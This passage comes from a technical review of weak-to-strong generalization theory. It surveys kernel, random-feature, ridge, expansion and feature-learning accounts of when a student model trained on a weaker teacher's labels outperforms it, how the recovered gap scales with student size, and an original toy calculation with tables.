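Early stopping acts as a filter, like P_s in the theorem of Xue and colleagues. Gradient descent learns the patterns with large kernel eigenvalues first. After training time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. At t = 5, that is about 99% for an eigenvalue of 1 and about 5% for an eigenvalue of 0.01. The true function lies in the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, while the narrow teacher's errors are spread over many patterns with smaller ones. A student stopped at the right time has therefore learned most of the true function and few of the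 teacher's errors.

For ReLU networks and a suitable polynomial target, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the ratio of student error to teacher error goes to zero as the teacher gets wider, so PGR approaches 1. They note that PGR is a coarse measure here because the teacher's error also goes to zero, so they ask how student error scales with teacher error.

The student's error is at most about the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a teacher error of 0.01, the bound would be about 0.001. This result depends on a Gaussian universality assumption, which treats the networks' random features as if they were Gaussian. For linear networks with a particular input distribution, the team proves a power of 2 without the assumption. In simulations, they fitted powers of 1.85 for ReLU networks and 2.03 for linear ones.

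They also prove that no random-feature model can do better than a power of 2 if the teacher is optimally trained. Oliveira and Paquette prove a version without unknown constants, using approximate formulas for the errors that closely match their simulations. If errors are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's. If the ceiling model has zero error, PGR measured in squared error is therefore at most 1 minus the teacher's error. The toy example from Xue and colleagues reaches this limit.

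This limits how much a student can improve on a very weak teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's error can't be lower than 0.81, however wide the student is.

Oliveira and Paquette show that ReLU students can reach the limit when the target is a single spherical harmonic, which is roughly a pure frequency for functions on a sphere. The result also assumes Gaussian universality. If the inputs have d dimensions and the harmonic has degree k, the teacher needs more than about dᵏ units. With dᵏ⁺¹ units, for example, the teacher's error shrinks like 1/d and the student's like 1/d². A teacher with fewer than about dᵏ units learns too little of the target for the student to improve on it substantially.

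When a target mixes several degrees, each takes a different amount of training time to learn, so the best stopping time for one may be wrong for another. Oliveira and Paquette give two examples in which the improvement falls short of quadratic for this reason. Most real tasks probably combine simple and complicated components, so the quadratic result is better read as a best case.

A ridge penalty can replace early stopping. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* shows that a student with this penalty can have a better scaling law than its teacher, meaning its error falls faster. Earlier work showed that this can't happen in linear regression without a penalty, which again suggests that the student has to filter the labels in some way.

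### Students with the same features

The filter can help even when the two models have identical features. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) give both models the same independent features with equal variance, and vary the ridge penalties and the number of examples. They derive exact formulas for both models' errors in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow together.

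The best penalty for the teacher in this setting is σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, d the number of features and n the number of true labels. Whether the student can win depends first on the teacher's penalty:

- If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, the student can never outperform it.
- If the teacher's penalty is too low and the student has more weak labels than features, any sufficiently small positive penalty makes the student better than the teacher.
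- If the teacher's penalty is too low and the student has fewer weak labels than features, the student loses information. Its penalty then has to fall within a certain range, and for some settings no penalty works.

A simple case shows how the student can improve on the teacher by shrinking the teacher's weights. Suppose the true weights have a total squared length of 1, the noise variance is 1, and the teacher has twice as many examples as features and no penalty. The teacher's weights equal the true weights plus random errors whose total squared length is also 1, so its error is 1 (excluding noise that no model could predict). A student with unlimited weak labels and a penalty of 1 halves each of the teacher's weights. The lost half of the signal and the remaining half of the random error each contribute (½)² to the student's error, for a total of 0.5. With the best penalty, the teacher's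 error would have been about 0.41.

The student in this case only compensates for a badly tuned teacher. It also does better than the quadratic limit allows, since the square of the teacher's error is 1. The two results are consistent because the limit applies only to optimally trained teachers. An experiment with a poorly regularized teacher could therefore show a large gain that is little evidence of superior knowledge in the student.

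Moniri and Hassani also let the student use a weighted penalty, which penalizes weights less in some directions than in others. If the true function lies in the lightly penalized directions, the student can outperform even an optimally tuned teacher. They suggest that better pretraining or a better-suited architecture could provide such a penalty in practice. A weighted penalty is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary one on rescaled features, so this mechanism reintroduces a difference in representation between student and teacher.

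*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also removes the penalties. Its teacher and student share the same features and training rule, and both fit their training data exactly, using the smallest weights that do so. The student can still outperform the teacher, and the number of weak labels alone determines whether it does.

This seems to conflict with Dong and colleagues, whose formula gives no gain if the two sets of features are the same. However, they assume the student has enough weak labels to determine its head. With fewer weak labels than features, a student fitted with the smallest weights that match the labels recovers only part of the teacher's solution, and may lose more of the teacher's error than of its signal.

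How much the student improves on its teacher depends on the features. If the features have equal variance, the student's expected error is a weighted average of the teacher's error and the error of a model that always predicts zero, so the student improves on the teacher only when the teacher is worse than predicting zero. If the variances differ, the student recovers more of the high-variance directions and can do better if the signal is concentrated there.

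A student can outperform its teacher without having different features, because a regularisation penalty, early stopping or a shortage of labels can also filter out some of the teacher's errors. But when the teacher is already well tuned, the more convincing explanations rely on the student being biased towards the feature directions that contain the true function, and good pretrained features are the most natural source of that bias.

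### Predicting results without labels

The prediction-gap formula contains the true labels y, which would be unavailable in the situation that weak-to-strong experiments are meant to represent. Xue and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound:

prediction gap ≤ C × ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖², plus small terms.

Here C is the average squared label, a constant for any one dataset. The norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the label-free quantity mentioned earlier, is the largest factor by which the combined matrix can stretch any list of labels. It measures the overlap between teacher errors and student features for the worst possible task on those inputs.

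The bound can be loose. In the toy example with η = 0.6, it gives 0.4, which is the teacher's own error, while the true prediction gap is 0.16. A tighter bound uses ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖ and is exact in that example, but it also includes the ceiling's error. Xue and colleagues use the norms only to rank teachers, and find the two norms about equally informative for that.

Their three tests used these models and datasets:

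| Student | Teachers | Datasets | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a molecular model | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two ethics datasets | Linear head |
| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, commonsense reading comprehension | Whole network |

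The norm and the student's error had strong rank correlations on all eight datasets. Of the three settings, the molecular one is closest to the theory, while the other two use classification instead of squared error.

The molecular test also separates the norm from model size. The 150 teachers came in three widths and had 1 to 50 passes of pretraining. Some narrow teachers with more pretraining produced better students than wider teachers with less, and the norm captured this. Among the smaller teachers for Qwen-7B, the size of a teacher's activations correlated poorly with the student's error, while the norm still correlated strongly.

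The norm's adjustable settings determine which features count as principal and how strong the effective penalty is. The student has one pair of settings, and all the teachers share another. The molecular and embedding tests used the same settings for every dataset. For Qwen-7B, the settings were tuned separately for each dataset and only the best result was reported, so those correlations are somewhat inflated. But the lowest correlation across all settings tried was still around 0.6, so tuning is unlikely to have produced the whole effect.

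A more serious concern is that some of the correlation may just reflect good teachers producing good students. A teacher with better features has a larger P_w, which tends to reduce the norm, and it also tends to give more accurate labels, which reduces the student's error. Predicting the student's error also differs from predicting its gain or PGR, since a student trained by a nearly perfect teacher would have low error but almost no gain. The norm is still useful for choosing a teacher when there are no true labels, but the tests support the specific claim about copied errors less directly than the high correlations suggest.

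P_s also stayed fixed within each test because the student didn't change. A better student would have a different P_s, and the theorem doesn't determine whether it would pick up more or fewer of the teacher's errors.

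## Accounts based on similar examples and on learned features

Most of the theorems so far concern squared error and a head trained on frozen features. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) instead bounds the student's error rate directly, for any kind of classifier. The bound relies on similarity between examples. Suppose the teacher mislabels one example but correctly labels many similar ones. A student that treats similar examples alike can copy the mistake only by getting the others wrong too, so fitting the weak labels as closely as possible favours the right answer.

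### Expansion and robustness

The theory needs a notion of similarity. Each input has a set of neighbours, which could be all the fluent paraphrases of a text or all the inputs with nearby representations. The relation has to be symmetric, but is otherwise free. Two further definitions build on it:

- A student is η-robust at an input if it gives a randomly chosen neighbour a different label with probability at most η. At η = 0, it gives every neighbour the same label.
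- A set B expands to a set A with parameters c and q if every part of B that makes up more than a share q of B has neighbours making up more than c times that share of A. In symbols, P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B) for every such part U, where N(U) is the set of neighbours of U.

Lang and colleagues' expansion condition has to hold only for the parts of B that the student's possible mistakes and successes could pick out, so it is less demanding than it looks.

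Now take all the examples of one true class, such as positive film reviews. Let α be the teacher's error rate on them, which must be below one half, D the share on which student and teacher disagree, and u the share on which the student is not robust. If the correctly labelled examples expand to the wrongly labelled ones, then

student error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αu/(1 − 2α).

The theorem also requires q to be below ¾(1 − 2α), and the share of examples where the student disagrees with the teacher or is not robust to be at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4. Without any assumption about neighbours, the best available bound is D + α, which is never lower than the teacher's own error, but expansion makes a lower bound possible.

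Suppose 100 positive reviews form 20 clusters of five, and the reviews in a cluster are all neighbours of each other. The teacher mislabels one review in each cluster, so it makes 20 errors. A perfectly robust student has to give all the reviews in a cluster the same label. It disagrees with the teacher once if it labels a cluster positive and four times if it labels it negative. The robust student that disagrees with the teacher least therefore labels every cluster positive, which makes it disagree with the teacher on 20 reviews and get all 100 right.

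A less well-trained robust student might label two of the clusters negative. It would make 10 errors and disagree with the teacher on 18 + 8 = 26 reviews. c is essentially 1, because any share of the correctly labelled reviews has neighbours among at least the same share of the wrongly labelled ones. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 10% for the first student and 16% for the second. The actual errors are 0% and 10%, so the bound is valid but loose.

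The same 20 errors can make the student worse than its teacher if they are concentrated in a few clusters. Suppose five clusters each contain four wrong labels and one right one, and the teacher is correct on all the others. The robust student that disagrees with the teacher least then labels all five clusters negative and makes 25 errors, five more than its teacher. Expansion fails because most of the correctly labelled reviews have no wrongly labelled neighbours, so the theorem does not apply. A teacher's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether the student improves.

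In the misfit theorem, more disagreement with the teacher means a larger gain, but here it raises the bound. The two results are compatible because, in the first arrangement, a perfectly robust student must disagree with the teacher at least 20 times, and those 20 disagreements are all corrections. Any further disagreement comes from the student's own errors.

A second theorem covers inputs that the teacher left unlabelled, for example because it was unsure. Suppose the unlabelled inputs expand both to the correctly labelled examples and to the wrongly labelled ones, with the same c and q. A perfectly robust student that fits the weak labels well enough then has an error on the unlabelled inputs of at most

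max(q, (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α))).

If each of the original 20 clusters also contains one unlabelled review, the student with two negative clusters gets two of the 20 unlabelled reviews wrong, or 10%. The formula gives the same result: (0.26 − 0.20)/0.6 = 10%. If the student isn't perfectly robust, the formula has an extra term proportional to the share of unlabelled inputs where the student is inconsistent.

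Requiring perfect robustness would exclude most finetuned networks, since small changes to an input can often flip their answers. Lang and colleagues therefore prove versions of their results for students that give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours. These versions need a stronger assumption, that the expansion still holds when a small fraction of the links between neighbours is ignored.

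### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using a rule rather than a model as the teacher. The rule labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and left it unlabeled otherwise. The student was a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. This choice matters because a classifier that only counts words could reproduce the rule exactly by putting weight on only those two words, and would then learn nothing about reviews that contain neither.

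The team used paraphrases as neighbours, generating them with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. Finding the part of the data with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so they retrained the student on different samples and used the smallest expansion they found. The table shows the results for reviews that the rule labelled. Disagreement and student error are the worst values from five training runs, and the bound comes from a slightly tighter form of the theorem.

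| Reviews | Teacher error | Disagreement | Expansion c | Bound on student error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The bound is below the teacher's error for negative reviews, where the student did improve on the teacher, and above it for positive reviews, where the student didn't. On unlabelled reviews, the student's error was 0.16 for negative reviews, against a bound of 0.37, and 0.29 for positive reviews, against a bound of 0.33. Both errors are well below the 0.5 of random guessing.

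This is encouraging, but two classes in one dataset are very little evidence. The search for the worst expansion could have missed a worse case, which would make the true bounds weaker. Like misfit, the bound depends on how much the trained student disagrees with its teacher, so it helps explain a result after training but doesn't predict one. Measuring expansion here also required true labels.

### Examples with easy and hard patterns

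Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, suggest where the helpful neighbours come from. They define an easy pattern as one that both the teacher and the student can use, and a hard pattern as one that only the student can use. Some examples contain only one kind of pattern, and overlap examples contain both.

For instance, a sarcastic review might contain the word "terrible". The teacher does not detect the sarcasm but labels the review correctly because of the word. From many such correctly labeled reviews, the student can learn that sarcasm indicates a negative review. It can then classify sarcastic reviews that contain no such word, which the teacher labels unreliably.

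Shin and colleagues formalize this with the expansion framework. Let ε be the teacher's error rate on hard-only examples of one class. If the wrongly labelled hard-only examples and the correctly labelled overlap examples satisfy the expansion condition with parameter c, then under conditions like those above the student's error on hard-only examples is at most

D_h + ε − 2cε(1 − D_o − u_o).

D_h is the student's disagreement with the teacher on hard-only examples. D_o is its disagreement with the teacher on correctly labelled overlap examples, and u_o is the share of those overlap examples on which the student is not robust. The student does best when it agrees with the teacher on examples where the teacher had an easy pattern to use.

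Every term in this inequality is a rate within one group, so it doesn't include the proportion of overlap examples in the dataset, which Shin and colleagues call the overlap density. The overlap density matters for a separate reason, sample size. The labels on hard-only examples are too noisy to teach the hard pattern, so the number of overlap examples determines how much useful data the student has.

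Real examples don't come labelled as easy or hard, so the team had to infer the groups. They classed an example as hard-only if the teacher had low confidence on it. They classed a remaining example as overlap if its representation had a large inner product with that of a hard-only example. They then trained students on datasets with shares of detected overlap ranging from 0% to 100%. One set of tests used 19 of the datasets from EleutherAI's replication and the same pair of models, but with linear probes. Another used nine datasets from the WRENCH benchmark. Its teacher was Snorkel, a method for combining several labelling rules, and its student was a small neural network.

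Student accuracy generally rose with the share of detected overlap. It approached the ceiling in some cases, but stayed near the teacher's or fell below it in others. Shin and colleagues attribute the poor cases to too few overlap examples or unreliable detection, which is plausible but makes the account hard to refute. Raising the share of detected overlap also removes examples on which the teacher was unsure, so part of the improvement could come from cleaner labels.

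Their simulation isolates the mechanism better. They kept 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and added overlap examples five at a time. Most of the student's improvement over the teacher came on hard-only test examples, as the theory predicts.

### Learning a feature that the teacher lacks

The overlap account assumes that the student can learn the hard pattern, but doesn't model how training would teach it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses that process step by step for a small network whose features change during training.

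Each input in their model has three patches, like an image cut into pieces. Two patches carry signals about the label and the third is random noise. Each of the two labels has one easy signal and one hard signal, and the hard signal can appear with either a plus or a minus sign. As in the model of Shin and colleagues, an example can have only easy signals, only hard signals, or both.

The teacher is a linear network that applies the same weights to each patch and adds up the results. Weights that give the right answer for a hard signal with a plus sign give the wrong one when the sign is minus, so the teacher can only guess on hard-only examples. If these examples make up a share p_h of the data, the teacher's error is about p_h/2. The student has an extra layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones. It can use some units for the plus version of the signal and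 others for the minus version, so it could in principle classify everything correctly.

Oh and colleagues train the teacher on true labels by gradient descent, then train the student on the teacher's yes-or-no answers. The student starts from small random weights, so its advantage comes from its architecture, not pretraining. The teacher uses the easy signal to correctly label examples that contain both signals, and training on these examples pushes the student's units towards the hard signal. On examples with only the hard signal, the teacher is right about half the time, so the effects of its right and wrong labels roughly cancel. The proof requires examples with both signals to outnumber hard-only examples by some constant factor.

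When weak labels are scarce relative to the noise, the outcome depends on the ratio

n × p_b² × h⁴ / (σ⁴ × d),

where n is the number of weak labels, p_b the share of examples with both signals, h the strength of the hard signal, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions in a patch. Above a certain constant, the student's error is close to zero. Below another constant, it is at least 0.12 × p_h, so the student keeps an error of the same order as its teacher's. In both cases, the student fits all its weak labels, including the wrong ones.

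When weak labels are plentiful, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorizes any noise. If training stops at the right moment, the student predicts the true label even for training examples the teacher mislabelled.

In simulations with p_h = p_b = 0.3, the teacher reached 85.1% accuracy, almost exactly what the theory predicts. A student trained on 75 weak labels stayed close to that accuracy, and one trained on 2,000 ended up clearly more accurate. With 20,000 labels, the student's accuracy became nearly perfect early in training and later declined. The proof requires more dimensions than training examples, but the simulation had only 2,000 dimensions, so the mechanism seems to hold somewhat beyond the theorem's conditions.

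The team also built a test from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard, surrounded every digit with noise, and joined digits into pairs that the student had to classify as both odd or both even. With 500 weak labels, the student was worse than its teacher on average (84.6% against 86.1%). With 1,000 it was better (88.3% against 85.9%), and with 2,500 its advantage shrank to 0.7 points. This rise and fall matches the theory, but the results varied by one to four points between runs, and the team had designed the images to resemble their model.

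### Whether correction requires underfitting

Xue and colleagues object that neighbourhood accounts explain correction only by underfitting, where the student fails to fit the teacher's mistakes, and so leave out benign overfitting. Oh and colleagues' results support this objection. In their model, the student can beat its teacher even after fitting every wrong label when data is scarce, but when data is plentiful it does so by stopping training before it fits them.

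The objection applies to Lang and colleagues' explanation of their result. They describe the student as unable to fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors, and they mainly consider a student that minimizes disagreement with the teacher over the whole population. Such a student can correct the teacher's mistakes only by underfitting.

Their inequality is more general than this explanation. D is the disagreement over all inputs of a given kind, including the vast majority the student never saw. A student could memorize a thousand wrong labels and still treat fresh inputs consistently. Its disagreement on the training set would be zero, but D would not be, and the theorem could still guarantee an improvement. However, the theorem takes D and the student's robustness as given, so it wouldn't explain how training produced such a student. Xue and colleagues derive the student's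 behaviour from its features, and Oh and colleagues from gradient descent.

### Knowledge from pretraining

In the experiments these theories try to explain, the student is pretrained on far more text than it is finetuned on. Moniri and Hassani include this pretraining in the nonlinear part of their work. They compare the task to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, which takes vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to the language, as well as logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful everywhere.

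The true answer in their model is the sum of an easy component and a hard one, each depending on a different direction in the input. Only the easy component correlates linearly with its direction, so the hard one, which could be a squared term, is much harder to detect from examples. The teacher is a two-layer network that starts with random weights and takes one gradient step on true labels. The student, whose first layer already contains the hard direction from pretraining, takes one gradient step on the teacher's labels.

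Moniri and Hassani prove that the teacher's first layer learns the easy direction but not the hard one, while the student's first layer ends up with both. They don't prove that the student makes better predictions, and the simulations in their main text cover only the ridge models. To use the hard direction, the student would also have to train its output layer. The two directions are independent, and the teacher's labels contain almost no information about the hard one, so an output layer fitted to those labels would probably ignore it.

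This is the problem identified in the kernel accounts, that a student can't supply a pattern missing from the weak labels. Shin et al. and Oh et al. avoid it by assuming that easy and hard patterns occur together and indicate the same label, so a correct label based on the easy pattern also carries information about the hard one.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) extends the analysis from one gradient step to many. It studies a reward model whose true score is a sum of contributions from several tasks, each depending on one direction. Pretraining has given the student a rough estimate of each direction, in the form of an s-dimensional subspace of the full d-dimensional space. The teacher is a small network that has already learned the direction for one target task.

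Their training procedure differs from ordinary finetuning on weak labels:

1. The student generates its own inputs, almost all of them within the subspace of the target task.
2. The teacher scores each input. The algorithm limits the score z to a narrow range and replaces it with z × eᶻ, which makes the hidden direction easier to detect.
3. The student updates its first layer after each example.

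If the target component is an even function and the teacher is accurate enough, roughly s^(3/2) examples are enough to align a constant fraction of the student's target units with the right direction. The student keeps its features for the other tasks as long as those tasks have enough units relative to the target task. By contrast, Awano and Suzuki show that standard finetuning on true labels with generic inputs can overwrite features that resemble the target.

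The simulation had two tasks, with d = 1,024 and s = 128. After 10,000 steps, target units with a good enough start reached an alignment of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and units for the other task kept their alignment. Under standard finetuning, the target units had not converged after 20 million steps, and units for the other task had drifted towards the target direction.

The student surpasses its teacher here in that it learns the target feature while remembering other tasks that the teacher never knew. PGR concerns only the target task, where the theorem guarantees an alignment only as good as the teacher's accuracy allows. Awano and Suzuki also don't analyse the output layer, and they note that training it on the teacher's scores would remove the contribution of the other tasks. Their comparison with standard finetuning changes the inputs, the source of the labels and how the labels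 are treated, so it doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones. The work is more convincing as an account of how finetuning can bring out a feature that pretraining only roughly located.

*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (Somerstep et al., 2024) treats weak-to-strong generalization as the transfer of a latent concept, an unobserved factor that determines how answers depend on inputs. For example, a pretrained model might be able both to answer accurately and to repeat popular misconceptions. Weak labels could then indicate which of these the task calls for, even if many of the labels are wrong.

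Within this framework, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports that training on weak labels gives a biased estimate of the target function, whether or not the labels are refined first. It instead proposes a method that separates the choice of concept from the content of the answers. The method learns concepts from source data that have both true and weak labels, and uses the new task's weak labels to estimate how much each concept contributes. It then matches concepts between the source data and the new task by how their weak labels behave, and combines the new proportions with the answers learned from the source data.

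A biased student can still be better than its teacher, so the framework is compatible with the gains Burns and colleagues observed, but those gains don't follow from it. If the framework is right, more weak labels alone would not bring a plainly finetuned student up to the ceiling.

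## Does the recovered gap grow with the student's size?

In the 2023 experiments, PGR rose with student size on language tasks, fell on chess puzzles and did not improve on the preference data. Burns and colleagues measured size by pretraining compute, so a "larger" student may differ from a smaller one in both its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on.

### The 2023 record

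On the language tasks, the median PGR across the 22 datasets rose with the size of both the teacher and the student. It exceeded 20% even when the teacher was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it was about 25%. Comparing the three settings, Burns and colleagues describe PGR on language tasks and preference data as increasing or roughly constant as the gap between the models widened. The median does not show that on some datasets larger models did worse even with true labels.

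On chess puzzles, PGR again rose substantially with teacher size, but for any given teacher it fell as the student got larger. PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size.

| Setting | PGR as the student grows | Agreement with the teacher as the student grows | Effect of bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Rises | Falls | Small improvement |
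| Chess puzzles | Falls | Falls | Clear improvement |
| Preference data | No improvement, usually near 10% | Falls | None |

(Bootstrapping means passing labels up through models of intermediate size.)

PGR can fall even when the student's accuracy improves. It rises with student size only if the larger student's accuracy gain, as a share of the rise in the ceiling, exceeds the smaller student's PGR. In the image experiment with AlexNet, the stronger student's gain was too small for this, so PGR fell although accuracy rose.

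The chess results look worse. With the smallest teachers, student accuracy stayed flat as the student grew. Burns and colleagues note that the curves may even show inverse scaling, where a larger model performs worse.

The language result may arise because larger models already know more about the task and so have less to learn from weak labels. Some evidence supports this. On seven language tasks, prompting a model without finetuning worked poorly at most sizes and much better for the largest models. When the prompt contained five examples with weak labels, the largest students matched or beat students finetuned on weak labels in the ordinary way.

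But larger models also knew more about chess. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, and puzzle accuracy without finetuning rose with model size. Some large students trained by much weaker teachers scored lower than the same models without finetuning. More prior knowledge therefore went with a lower PGR in chess, but a higher one in the other setting.

### Larger students agree less with the teacher

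Agreement is the share of test examples on which student and teacher give the same answer. For plain finetuning, agreement was high in all three settings and often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which means that students copied some of the teacher's mistakes. Larger students agreed with the teacher less. On language tasks, this drop was especially strong on examples the teacher got wrong, and it persisted when the team measured cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers.

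Burns and colleagues found this surprising, since a larger model has more capacity to imitate. They suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. They also point to similar findings in earlier work on distillation (training one model to reproduce another's outputs).

On yes-or-no tasks, though, part of the agreement trend is the PGR trend in another form. A student that disagrees with a wrong label must be right, so lower agreement on the teacher's errors means higher accuracy on those examples. The student's total gain is that improvement minus whatever it loses on examples the teacher got right. The agreement figures therefore describe how larger students improved, but they aren't independent evidence that they did.

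### Later experiments with open models

The closest later test of student size comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), which includes an out-of-distribution test on Amazon reviews. One teacher, Qwen2.5 0.5B, taught two students from the same family:

| Student | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |
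| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 50% |

The larger student gained 3.3 points when the ceiling rose by 4.9, so PGR went up. This result, from publicly downloadable models, agrees with the 2023 language result. But it covers only two students on one dataset, and the 7B figure depends on a gain of only 1.4 points. A Llama pair in the same test, with a 1B model teaching an 8B model, had a PGR of 11%. Its models are closer in size than those in either Qwen pair, but they also come from a different family, so the lower PGR can't be attributed to size alone.

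*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains in preference alignment when the student is larger, and also when the teacher and student are close in size. I would put little weight on it for this question, because it uses its own contrastive training method instead of plain finetuning. Its main comparison for student size also changes the teacher, with a 3B model teaching a 7B model in one case and a 1.5B model teaching a 3B model in the other.

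Work on pretraining gives some indirect evidence about the effect of teacher size. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) finds that distillation from a weaker teacher can improve a language model during pretraining, and that a larger teacher is not always better. In one test with 300 billion training tokens, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters gave better downstream performance than one with 8 billion. Distillation during pretraining differs from finetuning on weak labels, but these results are a reason not to treat "PGR rises with teacher size" as a law.

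None of these experiments covers nearly as wide a range as the 2023 ones, and none revisits chess. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from a single set of experiments, on models that outsiders can't use.

### Adding size to the theorems

The theorems take the pretrained student's features, or the set of functions it can learn, as given, and do not include parameter count or pretraining compute as variables. Deriving a trend with student size therefore requires a further assumption about how a larger student's features differ from a smaller one's.

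Misfit accounts give the wrong answer under their most natural assumption, that a larger student can represent everything a smaller one can and more. The larger student's closest fit to the teacher is then at least as close as the smaller one's, so misfit cannot increase with student size. With linear heads and a truth that both students can represent, the gain equals the misfit, so PGR in squared error cannot increase either. Agreement between student and teacher would tend to rise. The language result contradicts the prediction for PGR, and the results in all three settings contradict the prediction for agreement.

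Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on science questions, using student features that included all of the teacher's. The students barely improved on their teachers.

Misfit accounts alone allow PGR to rise or fall as the student grows. A defender could add the assumption that, in a short finetuning run, a large pretrained model reaches a different set of functions from a small one, not just a larger set, and that this set contains the truth but fewer of the teacher's mistakes. That assumption could well be right, but it isn't part of the theorem.

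Dong and colleagues come closer to deriving the rise. When the features of both models can represent the task almost perfectly, their formulas give

PGR ≥ 1 − c/d_w − (d_s/N) × (d_w − c)/d_w,

where d_w and d_s are again the teacher's and student's dimensions, c their overlap and N the number of weak labels. Size can enter through the evidence they cite that stronger pretrained models use fewer dimensions. The overlap can't exceed d_s, so a student with few dimensions has little room to copy the teacher's errors. Take a teacher with 100 dimensions and 2,000 weak labels. Even with the largest possible overlap, a student with 20 dimensions has a PGR of at least 0.79, and one with 10 dimensions at least 0.90.

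With that assumption, the account derives a lower bound on PGR that rises with student size, which is most of what is needed to explain the language result. The same assumption conflicts with the chess result, where PGR falls. For the account to predict that fall, larger students would have to use more dimensions for chess, overlap more with the teacher, or fail to represent the task well, and nobody has reported measuring any of these. The experiments of Dong and colleagues don't settle the question either. In their test on estimating age from face photographs, they used the same student throughout and varied the teacher across five ResNet image networks.

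In their account, the effect on PGR can also depend on how the teacher improves. In their synthetic experiments, PGR could fall when the teacher got more true labels, because the accidental errors that the student would have removed were already gone. In the 2023 experiments, PGR rose as the teacher got larger.

The random-feature theory of Medvedev and colleagues deals mainly with the teacher's size, and they derive that PGR rises with teacher width in their model. Its results for an infinitely wide student carry over to finite students only if those students are wide enough. In the simulations with ReLU networks, the student had 16,384 units and the teachers had between 16 and 256. The theory does not cover what happens as the student grows.

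Accounts based on similar examples allow the recovered gap to either grow or shrink as the student gets larger. A larger student may treat paraphrases more consistently, which tightens the bound of Lang and colleagues. It may also be better at telling similar examples apart, which would let it copy the teacher's isolated mistakes without getting neighbouring examples wrong. Oh and colleagues compare one kind of teacher with one kind of student, so their theory doesn't predict how the gap changes with student size.

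In the remaining account, the kernel one, the theorem doesn't determine how the student's filter P_s changes as the student grows. Varying the student in the toy example is the easiest way to see what could happen.

### The toy example with an imperfect student

The calculation in this part is original to this report. In the example of Xue and colleagues, the teacher's useful feature has a signal share of η. The teacher predicts ηy + √(η(1 − η))·ζ, where y is the true answer and ζ is noise, and its squared error is 1 − η. The student's useful feature is y.

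Suppose now that the student has an imperfect feature, √θ·y + √(1 − θ)·ξ. The noise ξ has variance 1 and is independent of y and, for now, of ζ. The student's own signal share, θ, is larger than η, and we model a larger student as one with a larger θ.

1. The student can only choose a number to multiply its feature by. With true labels the best choice is √θ, so the ceiling's error is 1 − θ.
2. For any other multiplier m, the error is 1 − θ + (√θ − m)². The last term is the prediction gap.
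3. With weak labels, the best multiplier is the average product of the student's feature and the teacher's prediction, which is η√θ.
4. The student's error is therefore 1 − θ + θ(1 − η)².
5. The gap between teacher and ceiling is (1 − η) − (1 − θ) = θ − η, so PGR = 1 − θ(1 − η)²/(θ − η).

The last expression rearranges to

PGR = η(θ(2 − η) − 1)/(θ − η).

PGR rises with θ for every value of η, because its slope, η(1 − η)²/(θ − η)², is positive. But the student beats the teacher only if θ is above 1/(2 − η), which is about 0.71 when η is 0.6.

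A better teacher raises PGR only up to a point. For a student with θ = 0.9, PGR rises from 0.27 at η = 0.3 to 0.64 at η = 0.8, then drops to 0.35 at η = 0.88, when the teacher is almost as good as the student.

Independent noise is a strong assumption for two models with similar pretraining data. If ξ and ζ have correlation ρ, the student's multiplier becomes

η√θ + ρ√(η(1 − η)(1 − θ)).

This is always below √θ, so any positive correlation brings the student closer to its ceiling. Shared noise helps, even though it sounds like shared mistakes, because this student has one feature and can't copy the noise separately from the signal. Sharing noise only makes the weak labels correlate more strongly with that feature, which offsets some of the teacher's shrinkage.

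The table compares independent noise with identical noise (ρ = 1) for η = 0.6.

| Student's signal share θ | PGR, independent noise | Misfit, independent noise | PGR, identical noise | Misfit, identical noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.12 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

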